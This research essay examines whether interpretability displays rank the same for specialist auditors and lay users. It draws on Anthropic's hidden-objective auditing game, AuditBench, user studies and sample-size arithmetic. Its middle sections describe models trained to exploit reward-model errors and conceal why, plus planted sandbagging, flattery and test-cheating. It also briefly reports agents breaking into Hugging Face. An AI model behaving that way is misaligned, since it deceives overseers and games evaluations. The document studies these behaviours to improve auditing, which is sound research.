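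OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use their own platform to analyse models' internals during training.

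Only Goodfire's assignment focuses on interpretability. The other assessors will probably spend more time on test results, training data and records of flagged behaviour. They are expert auditors but not necessarily interpretability specialists, so a display that works for Goodfire's staff may not work for METR's. The groups are also small. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have 12 members in total, the same number as the expert group in the Titanic study.

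### A model that tries to please its graders

AI companies train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced a chatbot that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users would not want that.

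The researchers invented 52 errors in how reward models score responses. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and to responses that state the population of any country they mention. An AI system wrote about 520,000 documents describing these errors as the findings of a fictitious Oxford study, and the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and to conceal why it did so. Given prompts designed to draw out an admission, the model discussed the errors in about 40% of its replies before the concealment training and 3% afterwards.

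The researchers used the remaining five errors to test whether the model had acquired an objective or only 47 separate habits. One supposed error was that reward models give lower scores to answers about the environment if they mention climate change. The original model's answers happened to fit these five supposed preferences in 17% of the cases where they applied. This rose to 20% after training on the documents, 34% after training on example answers and 45% after reinforcement learning. The researchers never rewarded those five behaviours, so the model had generalised from what it had read about reward models.

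The planted objective gave the researchers a known answer to check the auditors' findings against, as the planted triggers in image classifiers did. But auditors of this model had to find a common cause for dozens of seemingly unrelated odd behaviors, rather than one trigger for one wrong label.

### Four teams

Four teams that knew nothing about the model's training had about three days to investigate it. They began with an open-ended search for worrying behaviour. The organisers then asked them to explain why the model finished a poem with extra lines about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. For its report to be correct, a team had to attribute this habit to reward model errors and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

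Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. One sample contained 4.5 million sequences, about 450 of which came from the invented documents. Finding any of these practically solved the puzzle, so Marks and colleagues recorded how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the errors. In the table, elapsed hours count the time when at least one team member was working, and researcher-hours add up every member's time.

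| Team | Members | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Weights, data, autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Solved |
| 2 | 6 | Weights, data, autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Solved |
| 3 | 4 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Solved |
| 4 | 5 | Conversation through an API only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Not solved |

Jack Lindsey solved the puzzle for Team 1 on his own. He gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant is an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, a phrase borrowed from the game's instructions. He then went through the autoencoder features that were active at the full stop. The display for each feature showed passages from the training data, shaded where the feature was most active. After almost 200 features, he reached one whose passages described errors in reward models. Even if he did nothing else for 90 minutes, he averaged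 less than half a minute per feature.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and catalogued its strange behaviour. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. These led them to traces of the training process the organisers had accidentally left in the data, which suggested new ways to question the model. Finally, they put the behaviours they had found into a single prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward model errors.

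Team 3 worked from the model's outputs and the training data. They got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study by having it continue text that it would not normally write. They were about to search the data for those terms when they found the documents through an unrelated search for a fictional name, one of several that the AI that wrote the documents tended to reuse. Marks and colleagues believe that the planned search would have succeeded immediately, so the accident probably made little difference to how long the team took.

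Team 4 could only talk to the model. They identified fewer than 15% of its reward-seeking behaviours and never found the cause. They noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. But without the training data, they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly.

### How much the autoencoder contributed

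Comparing only Team 1 with Team 3 overstates the evidence for autoencoders. Team 1 had them and took 1.5 researcher-hours, while Team 3 could not use them and took 10. But Team 2 also had autoencoders, and the two teams with them averaged about 16 researcher-hours, more than Team 3. Their elapsed time averaged 6.25 hours, almost the same as Team 3's 6. The gap between Teams 1 and 2, which had the same tools, was larger than the gap between either of them and Team 3.

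The organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders, but Lindsey, working from New York, found the documents before most of his colleagues in California were awake. The organisers then put Lindsey and anyone who had seen his solution in Team 1, and the rest of the planned team in Team 2. Team 1 therefore has the best time partly because the organisers formed it around someone who had already succeeded.

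Luck could produce such a result even if the auditors were equally skilled. Suppose that each of the ten people in the original team worked alone, was equally likely to find the answer in any hour of work, and would take 15 hours on average. The chance that a particular person finds it within 90 minutes is

1 − e^(−1.5/15) ≈ 10%

The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − e^(−10 × 1.5/15) ≈ 63%

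These assumptions are invented, and an auditor usually gets closer to the answer as they work. Still, one very fast success in a group of ten is weak evidence that the person or the tool was exceptional.

There are independent reasons to think that Lindsey was unusually well prepared. He had trained and tuned the models of internal features that Team 1 mainly used. He is also the first author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that Marks and colleagues altered for the game. Of his team-mates, Adam Pearce had contributed to the tools for displaying features, and Jonathan Marcus had built the back end of an interactive interface. Team 2 included Shan Carter, who led the design of that interface, and others who had trained autoencoders or written software for analysing them.

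The effect of these auditors' expertise is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the displays, because many of those who used the displays had built them. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, researchers could at least give SHAP charts to one data scientist and GAM charts to another. These auditors could probably tell a meaningful feature from a common artefact because they had seen many of both, and an auditor new to the interface might do much worse. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will have the same problem, since its researchers will bring their own platform.

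An earlier trial of the game suggests that good tools and research experience are not always enough to find the objective. Fabien Roger, another of the paper's contributors, had the same access as Teams 1 and 2 and did not find it in nine hours, although he investigated a prototype, which may have been harder to audit than the final model. If the organisers had used his result in place of Lindsey's, autoencoders would have looked much less impressive.

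### The question Lindsey asked

Marks and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about crediting the autoencoder. After the game, they ran a semantic search, using a small model unconnected with the one under audit to rank documents by how close they were in meaning to Lindsey's sentence. One of the invented documents came 20th, so an auditor could have solved the puzzle with that sentence and a search engine, without looking inside the model.

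The sentence was therefore a large part of the solution. Whoever wrote it had to suspect that the training data might discuss an AI's bad behaviour, and that describing such behaviour would activate the right feature. The researchers who ran the search already knew that the sentence worked, so the test doesn't show that an auditor with only a search engine would have thought of it. But if two people use the same display and one asks a better question, their results differ because of skill, not the format.

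Autoencoders did better than the search when the researchers started from an example of the strange behaviour. Searching with a recipe that inappropriately contains chocolate finds more recipes, but the features active while the model writes such a recipe include ones about reward model errors. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by altering features of this kind. An auditor could get from a symptom to its cause without first guessing the cause. This advantage comes from the information autoencoders provide, so it gives no reason to prefer highlighted passages to, say, a graph or a written summary of the same features.

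Specialists can also miss evidence they already have. Team 3 had the model produce text from an empty prompt, and nobody noticed that a few of the long outputs briefly mentioned the reward model errors. The passages Lindsey found were in ordinary English, and a lay reader could have followed most of them, but would have needed to know that reward models help train chatbots to see why the passages mattered. Novices might have done badly in the game however well the interface presented the features, but none took part.

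### Access and employer

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the game, calls access to the training data crucial because the one team without it failed. But that team also had no model weights or autoencoders, and it had one day instead of two for the second part of the audit. Its five members came from outside Anthropic and were affiliated with ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a research training programme. The successful teams were made up of Anthropic employees, who presumably knew more about how a normal Claude model behaves.

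The fairest comparison is between Teams 3 and 4, because both examined the model only through its outputs, even though Team 3 was allowed to use the weights. Team 3 could also search the training data, which probably explains much of the difference, since it let the team trace a vague mention of an Oxford study to the document that explained the planted objective. But two members of Team 3 had also developed effective ways of questioning the model. Marks and colleagues are confident that Team 4 could in principle have found the answer by the same route, because the model describes the fictitious study in detail when asked about it by name.

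The researchers call summarising the teams' performance "subtle" because the teams differed in size and in how long each person worked. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. With only four teams, the effect of even a clean difference in tools would have been hard to detect. The organisers gave everyone with autoencoders access to the same features and did not assign some people to a list and others to a graph, so the game does not show which format works better for specialists or for novices.

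Auditors' skill is still hard to separate from their access in the audits of late 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI's assessors work under different terms. Transluce, for example, can see only the models and documents that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR is auditing models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may find more at one company than at the other only because it can see more there.

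### An AI agent as the auditor

Exercises like this are hard to repeat because they need scarce specialists, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a publicly available version of the game's model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the prompting methods that had worked on the original model failed on this one. The researchers found a feature that was active when the model exploited many of the supposed errors. But in the unaltered Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor who relied on a short label might well have skipped it. No human teams audited the new model, and the researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

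*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions one later game with human teams, which Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025. Its target models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could see only the models' outputs could not identify them. As *AuditBench* describes it, the game, like Team 4's failure, is evidence about auditors' access to the model, not about ways of displaying its internals.

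*AuditBench* replaces the human auditor with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests and criticising AI regulation. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. It ended each investigation with up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, so every tool's overall score is based on 896 attempts.

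| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion | About 35% |
| Text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Replies from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues ordinary text instead of replying as a chatbot. The plain tool and the version with a helper both use this ability, but the helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Adding it raised the success rate by about 23 points. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where the tool was available. The plain tool's low score therefore reflects the agent's failure to use it more than a lack of useful information.

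### Evidence on the screen and evidence understood

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. According to their summary of the work, they measured it by first running each tool on the models without an agent and having a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. They then compared this with how often an agent found the behaviour using the tool. Several tools did well when the judge assessed their output but did little to improve the agent's success rate.

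In one case, a model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. An autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are close to the planted behaviour. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. An auditor with more programming experience might have thought to give the model a problem with no solution.

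If we leave aside what an auditor would find without the tool, the probability of success is roughly

success = u × e × r

where u is the probability that the auditor uses the tool properly, e is the probability that its output then contains the evidence, and r is the probability that the auditor recognises it. A test without an auditor measures only e. The other two terms depend on the person or agent as well as on the tool, and they can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, both auditors always use the tool properly, so u = 1.

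| | Long feature list | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Output contains the evidence | 80% | 50% |
| Weaker auditor recognises it | 30% | 70% |
| Weaker auditor succeeds | 24% | 35% |
| Stronger auditor recognises it | 90% | 90% |
| Stronger auditor succeeds | 72% | 45% |

The summary is better for the weaker auditor because it is easier to understand. The stronger auditor can handle the long list and benefits from what the summary leaves out. Nobody has shown that novices and specialists differ in this way, but an auditor's skill clearly affects any score they get with a tool.

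A tool can also do harm by replacing better work. Agents that read the summaries of an automated audit questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them. The data scientists in *Interpretability Gone Bad* similarly spent far less time on the problem when they had a ready-made chart. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Someone familiar with steering would expect some false confessions and might discount them.

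Running one agent 896 times gives a precise estimate for that agent, but the sample still contains only one auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and much more capable ones are available by late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of support may matter less as agents improve. If so, the helper's 23-point benefit would shrink for a stronger agent, and the order of the tools could change.

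The order also depends on the target. Tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker of the two methods for training the model not to confess. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. On one of the easier models, which criticises AI regulation, an autoencoder increased the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. An evaluation based on that model alone would have made the autoencoder look very valuable, although it helped little overall.

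An agent that reads text also cannot stand in for a person looking at a chart, because colour, layout and the effort of finding a bar on a screen do not affect it. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the autoencoder's output in several stages because the raw lists were too long and noisy for the agent. Human specialists might want some of what the filters removed, just as the experts in the Titanic study wanted denser plots than the novices did.

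However, human auditors now rely on such agents, and the agents' reports have become another display format. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often left out key details and were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Written explanations made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and these investigators could likewise have accepted errors in the agents' reports. Greenblatt recognised the problem, but no experiment has measured how many such errors specialists catch.

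## Measuring expertise and separating its effect from that of format

Several auditors in Anthropic's exercise had built the tools they used, so they were clearly experts. In other studies, participants counted as experts if they answered yes to a single question. The table compares twelve studies by how the researchers measured expertise and whether they tested its effect on the format ranking.

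| Study | Participants | Measure of expertise | Task | Outcome | Did the ranking change with expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues (2020 survey) | 197 data scientists | Self-rated experience | Read SHAP or GAM charts | Accuracy | Not tested |
| Naqvi and colleagues | 12 experts, 11 novices | Knowledge test and interview | Explore a model with SHAP | Accuracy, preferences | Preferences differed; accuracy per chart not reported |
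| Collaris and colleagues | 546 crowdworkers | Self-rated knowledge | Read three SHAP charts | Accuracy | Tested, no change found |
| Delarue and colleagues | 66 people | Self-rated familiarity | Judge a book recommendation | Agreement with statements | No test reported |
| Ul Ain and colleagues | 54 people | Two self-rated items | Use a study recommender | Trust, satisfaction | Tested, no change found |
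| Kayser and colleagues | 85 medical students and doctors | Medical training | Judge findings on X-rays | Accuracy | Not tested |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 96 AI students, 83 crowdworkers | AI course and short test | Rank three robots | Impressions | Gap between two formats changed; neither overtook written reasons |
| Spillner and colleagues | 283 crowdworkers | One yes-or-no question | Predict who graduates | Switching to the AI's answer | Text less persuasive to experienced people |
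| Borowski and colleagues | 10 experts, 13 lay people | Familiarity with one type of network | Match photographs to a unit | Accuracy | Tested, no change found |
| Eidt and Feldhus | 18 computer science students | Experience with language models | Answer questions on charts | Accuracy | Not tested |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 non-experts | No research background | Learn how a model works | Knowledge test | No experts took part |
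| Marks and colleagues | 19 auditors in four teams | Professional work or research training | Find a planted objective | Success, time | Formats not varied |

Five of the twelve studies tested whether expertise changed the format's effect on the listed outcome. Three found no change, but only Borowski and colleagues estimated the interaction precisely enough to nearly rule out a reversal. The two that found a change measured impressions and persuasion. None of the five set out to recruit interpretability specialists.

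The studies in the table also define "expert" differently. An undergraduate who had worked a lot with language models could count as an expert for Eidt and Feldhus but as a novice for Naqvi and colleagues, whose novices included students and software developers.

Self-ratings of expertise may also correspond only weakly to test scores. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) asked people to evaluate software that builds models automatically. The 38 people in the analysis rated their own data science expertise and numeracy, and took tests of numeracy and of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. The self-ratings formed one cluster and the test scores another. The correlation between the clusters was 0.37, so they shared about 14% of their variation. People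 with higher test scores reported making better sense of the software's output, but self-rated ability did not help to predict this.

A sample of 38 people is small for this kind of analysis. None of the tests covered machine learning, so a participant who really was a data scientist but had ordinary numeracy would also have weakened the correlation. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a five-point scale as the only measure of skill, and most of the studies that tested the interaction relied on self-reports of some kind.

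### Knowledge of machine learning, the domain and the tool

Designing a better test also requires deciding which kind of expertise to measure. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. It distinguishes formal knowledge, learned from textbooks and courses; instrumental knowledge, which is skill in using tools; and personal knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. Each can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the social setting in which people use the model. Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability with this scheme and found instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 and personal knowledge of it, such as tricks of the trade, in only two.

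The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 knew machine learning but were only moderately familiar with SHAP or GAMs. The clinicians in the X-ray study knew the domain. Jack Lindsey, the fastest auditor in Anthropic's exercise, knew the theory and the tool, and had first-hand knowledge from training such tools. Calling all of them experts obscures differences in knowledge that could make a display work for one and fail for another.

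The distinction also affects how to respond to a difference between specialists and novices. If specialists do better with an attribution graph because they have read hundreds of them, a few days of practice might give novices most of the benefit, and the format ranking would depend more on training than on who the reader is. Practice would help much less if specialists do better because they understand how a language model computes. Researchers who record only job titles can't tell which explanation is right.

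Suresh and colleagues use the scheme to decide who can stand in for whom. If researchers can't recruit enough doctors, medical students may be able to take their place because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. By the same reasoning, AI students could stand in for auditors on a task that depends on textbook knowledge, but they would be poor substitutes on one that depends on having seen many features that look meaningful and turn out not to be.

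### Changing the material instead of the people

Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so Ford and Keane (2022) varied the material instead in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. They recruited 96 native English speakers through Prolific and showed them handwritten digits that a neural network had classified. Half were the familiar digits 0 to 9, and half were numerals in Kannada, an Indian script that these participants were unlikely to know. Each classification came with an explanation, which consisted of the three most similar images from the network's training data. Participants rated whether the classification was right on a scale from 1 to 5.

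If ratings of 4 or 5 count as "right" and 1 or 2 as "wrong", people recognised nearly all of the network's correct classifications of familiar digits and 90% of its correct classifications of Kannada numerals. They spotted 77% of its errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada numerals. They didn't seem to notice that they were doing much worse on the Kannada numerals. When the network was wrong, they rated the explanations slightly more helpful for Kannada numerals (3.71 out of 5) than for familiar digits (3.49), and their trust in the system did not differ significantly.

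Every participant was an expert in one script and a novice in the other, so differences in pay, motivation or general ability between two groups of recruits can't explain the result. Domain knowledge evidently matters a lot for finding errors. But the script changed along with familiarity, and Kannada numerals may simply be harder to tell apart. Ford and Keane chose images that a computer measure of similarity rated as comparable across the two scripts, which only partly rules this out. Adding a group of people who read both scripts would be a better test. If they find Kannada numerals just as easy, the 34-point gap comes from familiarity.

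Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't show this, because everyone saw the explanations, always in the same format. It also doesn't address knowledge of machine learning, which researchers cannot vary within a person by changing the pictures.

### Do differences between users matter?

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, found that very few user characteristics made a difference, and they ask whether personalizing explanations is a "rabbit hole". The 149 participants, recruited through Prolific, spent 20 minutes checking comments that a classifier had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the display highlighted the ten most influential words and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants then answered 12 questions about how the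 system worked, for up to 15 points.

The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted how well people understood the system. Only age and openness to new ideas did. Scores were about 0.6 points lower for every ten additional years of age. More open people also scored lower, but the researchers warn that openness is hard to measure reliably with their short personality questionnaire. Age and the five traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

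This evidence is useful, partly because the outcome it measures has right answers. If it holds up, an experiment on display formats can treat lay users as roughly one group and doesn't need to balance them by gender or personality. Nimmo and colleagues also point out that a system has to collect information about its users before it can adapt to them, which is hardly worthwhile for someone who will see only one explanation. It is more likely to be worthwhile for auditors, who may use the same display every week.

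The study provides little evidence about auditors, though, because hardly anyone in it knew much about AI. Experience averaged 3.15 on a scale from 0 to 10, with nobody above 6 and about 95% of people between 1 and 4. The understanding score changed by −0.13 for each extra point of experience (95% confidence interval about −0.58 to 0.32). Even if this relationship stays linear at higher levels of experience, someone six points more experienced could score anywhere from 3.5 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Everyone also saw the same kind of explanation, so the researchers could not test whether experience changes which format is best. They acknowledge both limits and suggest that designers look at larger differences, such as those between data scientists, domain experts and auditors.

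### Why interactions need so many people

Finding out whether the format ranking differs between such groups means estimating an interaction, and estimates of interactions are much less certain than estimates of a format's average effect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the arithmetic for a balanced experiment. Of N people, half are experts and half are novices, and half of each group sees each format. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) are

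average format effect: 2σ / √N

interaction: 4σ / √N

The average effect is a difference between two halves of the sample. The interaction is a difference between two such differences, each estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

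A study with just enough people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. Estimates of the interaction that did reach significance would average more than three times its true size, because only estimates well above the true size would be significant.

The factor of 16, however, is too pessimistic for ranking reversals, the case that matters most here, because it assumes that a format helps both groups, for instance by 25 points in one and 15 in the other. In a ranking reversal the effects have opposite signs, so the interaction is always more than twice the average effect and is easier to detect than that average. In the invented example of text and graphs from the start of the report, the graph's effects of −15 and +12 points average −1.5, while the interaction is 27. The required sample size then depends on the absolute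 size of the reversal. With one yes-or-no answer per person, detecting 27 points with 80% power takes about 430 people, half of them experts. Detecting a reversal from +4 to −4 takes about 4,900.

Researchers often start with a result from novices and want to know whether the effect is weaker in another group. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that if the original experiment used 100 people in two conditions, and the effect is 70% smaller in the new group, the follow-up needs 800 people to have the same power. Here, 400 of them would be interpretability specialists.

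Nobody can recruit 400 specialists for a chart experiment. A more realistic sample is 20 experts and 400 novices, with half of each group seeing each format and everyone giving one yes-or-no answer. The variance of such an answer is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half of the answers are right. The standard error of the interaction is then

√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10 + 0.25/200 + 0.25/200) ≈ 0.229

For 80% power, the true interaction has to be 2.8 times its standard error, so the smallest interaction this experiment could reliably detect is about 64 percentage points (2.8 × 0.229 ≈ 0.64). For example, text would have to lead by 32 points among novices and trail by 32 among experts. The experiment would miss the 27-point interaction more than two-thirds of the time.

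Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the two groups of ten experts. Replacing the 400 novices with a million would lower the detection threshold only from 64 points to 63, while adding ten experts would lower it to 53. The large crowdworker samples in this field are therefore almost no help in determining whether results transfer to experts. Equal group sizes aren't enough either when the groups are small. With five people in each cell, as in *Explaining AI Without Code*, an interaction in questionnaire scores would have to be about 2.5 standard deviations to be detectable, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

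### Getting more from each expert

When experts are scarce, researchers can ask each of them for more answers. Suppose that each expert judges twelve cases with one format, and that stable differences in ability account for 20% of the variation in single answers. Averaging the twelve answers measures each person much better than a single answer does, which lowers the threshold from 64 points to 33. Even unlimited cases per person would only lower it to about 29 points, because the ten experts who got the graph may happen to be more able than the ten who got the text.

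Giving everyone both formats separates the effect of ability from that of format. Each person does six cases with text and six with the graph, and the researchers subtract one score from the other. An unusually able person scores higher with both, so ability cancels out.

| What each of the 20 experts and 400 novices does | Smallest interaction detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| One case with one format | 64 points |
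| Twelve cases with one format | 33 points |
| Twelve cases, six with each format | 17 points |
| The same, if the format's benefit varies between people (standard deviation of 15 points) | 19 points |

The last row is the most realistic, since some specialists will get more out of a graph than others. All four figures are slightly optimistic for groups this small, but they help explain how Borowski and colleagues could learn so much from 23 people, each of whom completed 80 trials with each kind of image.

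Those trials took seconds, but Lindsey's fast audit took an hour and a half. Twelve cases of that length would take a specialist more than two working days. The order effects in the housing study by Collaris and colleagues suggest that seeing one format also changes how people read the next, so researchers have to vary the order and check whether it matters. Collaris and colleagues gave each person only two of their three charts to limit fatigue, and estimated that each further chart would have needed about 100 more participants. An experiment with specialists can probably compare two formats.

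More cases help only if they differ. If all twelve involve similar faults, the experiment measures precisely which format is better for that kind of fault, but not whether the result holds for other kinds.

### Why reweighting novices doesn't produce auditors

It would be much cheaper to keep the novices and adjust the data. Survey researchers do this routinely. If a poll contains too few young people, they count each young respondent more than once. The weight for people with a given level of skill would be

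weight = share of auditors at that level / share of novices at that level

Suppose that 90% of auditors would get a high score on a test of interpretability, but only four of 400 novices do. Each of the four gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and together they determine 90% of the result. The reweighted sample is about as informative as five people. If none of the 400 has a high score, the formula divides by zero, and adding more low-scoring novices does not help. Reweighting requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that every kind of person in the target group must also appear in the sample.

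A regression is more dangerous because it produces an estimate even when the novices' and auditors' expertise scores don't overlap. If the graph lowers accuracy by 15 points among people with low scores and by 7 among those with middling scores, a straight line through these two results predicts a gain of 1 point at the auditors' level. The true effect could just as well be a gain of 12 or a loss of 10, and the novices' data would not show that the line was wrong.

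Reweighting can also correct only for what researchers have measured. A crowdworker and an auditor with the same test score may still differ in the personal knowledge that Suresh and colleagues describe, such as a sense of which features are worth a second look. Reweighting is more promising between groups that share many skills, as data scientists and interpretability specialists probably do. An experiment with a few hundred data scientists might support a cautious estimate for specialists with a similar background.

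### Students and professionals in software engineering

Software engineering researchers have had the same argument for years, because most of their experiments use students. *The Price of Using Students* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2018) found that 139 (8%) of the 1,752 participants in recent experiments from three journals were professionals. Sjøberg and Bergersen worry that experiments on students can point to the wrong tool for industry, and they give examples of what they call a reversal effect. In one, working in pairs helped junior developers and hindered senior ones. In another, a set of standard design patterns mostly hurt students but mostly helped the most experienced and knowledgeable professionals.

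Sjøberg and Bergersen's examples are the best precedents for a format ranking that changes with expertise. Design patterns resemble a dense display in that readers need some expertise before they benefit from either. Because Sjøberg and Bergersen chose the examples to make a point, they show that reversals happen but not how often.

Salman, Misirli and Juristo, in *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?*, compared the code that students and professionals wrote using test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the program. Apart from minor differences, neither group did better, and the researchers concluded that students and professionals perform alike when a technology is new to them. A new display format might likewise put novices and specialists on an equal footing, but equal scores would not show that the format's effect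 on novices transfers to specialists. In the invented example, novices and experts score almost the same with text, but the graph has opposite effects on them.

Students can even outperform professionals. Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, compared 62 students with 42 professionals at fixing bugs planted in a version of Pac-Man. The students fixed more, but they had 40 minutes for four bugs, while the professionals had 45 minutes for six and were interrupted three times by a simulated customer or manager. The students had also trained for the task and done several similar sessions. Romano and colleagues report these differences and draw no firm conclusion. Their comparison combines two studies with separate purposes. Comparing crowdworkers from one interpretability study with auditors from another would have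 the same weakness, even if both groups had examined the same planted fault.

Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend measuring skill directly with a pre-test, which can be as simple as one task that everyone does in the same way before the experiment. In their studies, years of experience correlated with performance at about 0.30, which leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. They also expect students and professionals to overlap partly in skill, with some graduate students ahead of some junior professionals, but they had data only for the professionals and drew the students' curves from theory.

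Their commentary is part of a debate that the journal editors Feldt, Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2018. Another contributor, Per Runeson, is less optimistic about characterizing participants. In one of his early experiments, more experienced reviewers found fewer faults. He also cites a framework that lists 170 factors in software development, where even two values for each would give more combinations than there are atoms in the Earth. An experiment can't control for everything that distinguishes an auditor from a crowdworker, but it can measure the few kinds of knowledge most likely to change how a person uses a display.

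### An experiment that could settle it

The experiment below would compare an attribution graph with a written list of the same features, connections and weights. A fixed template would produce the list, so neither format would contain an interpretation the other lacks.

**Participants.** About 40 interpretability specialists and 120 lay users would take part. METR's and Apollo's teams inside AI companies are too small to supply 40 specialists, so the researchers would have to recruit from many organisations. Sjøberg and Bergersen report that professionals turn up reliably when researchers pay their employers for time during working hours. A third group of data scientists would be worth adding to fill the gap in skill between the other two.

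In a pre-test, all participants would answer questions on machine learning, read a few simple displays of both kinds, and look for a fault in a practice model using conversation alone. These tasks would give separate scores for theory, skill with the tool and general auditing ability. The researchers would keep the scores as numbers, because grouping them into "high" and "low" discards information.

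**Cases.** Each participant would examine the same fourteen language models. Twelve would each have one planted mechanism, and two would be unaltered, to measure how often people report faults that aren't there. The behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted for *AuditBench* would be a good starting point. Participants could talk to the model and view the display for any prompt they wrote, since choosing what to look at is part of an auditor's skill. At half an hour per model, this would take seven hours. Both groups would get the same training, time limits and bonus for correct answers.

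Each participant would use the graph for half of the models and the list for the other half. The experimenters would randomize which models go with which format and which format comes first. No participant would see the same model twice. Graders who don't know the participant's group or format would score the written diagnoses.

The researchers would preregister one main test, the interaction between format and group. Data Colada suspects that many published interactions exist only because someone kept trying different ways of splitting the sample. A second planned analysis would replace group with the three pre-test scores to see which kind of knowledge accounts for any difference.

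The interaction alone would not show whether the ranking transfers, so the plan also needs a rule for deciding that. The ranking transfers if the graph's effect among specialists is clearly on the same side of zero as among lay users, and reverses if it is clearly on the opposite side. Otherwise, the researchers should say that the question remains open, as Lincroft and colleagues did when they reported neither an advantage for their tool nor equivalence.

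This experiment could detect an interaction of about 22 points with 80% power, under the assumptions of the last table and if the effects vary by about 20 points from one planted mechanism to the next. It would detect the 27-point interaction of the invented example more than 90% of the time. But it might not confirm a reversal even if specialists truly gained 12 points from the graph, because the margin of error for specialists alone would be about 9 points for these twelve mechanisms and about 15 for mechanisms of this kind in general. Planting 24 mechanisms and giving each participant a random twelve would cut the wider margin to about 12 points without taking more of the specialists' time.
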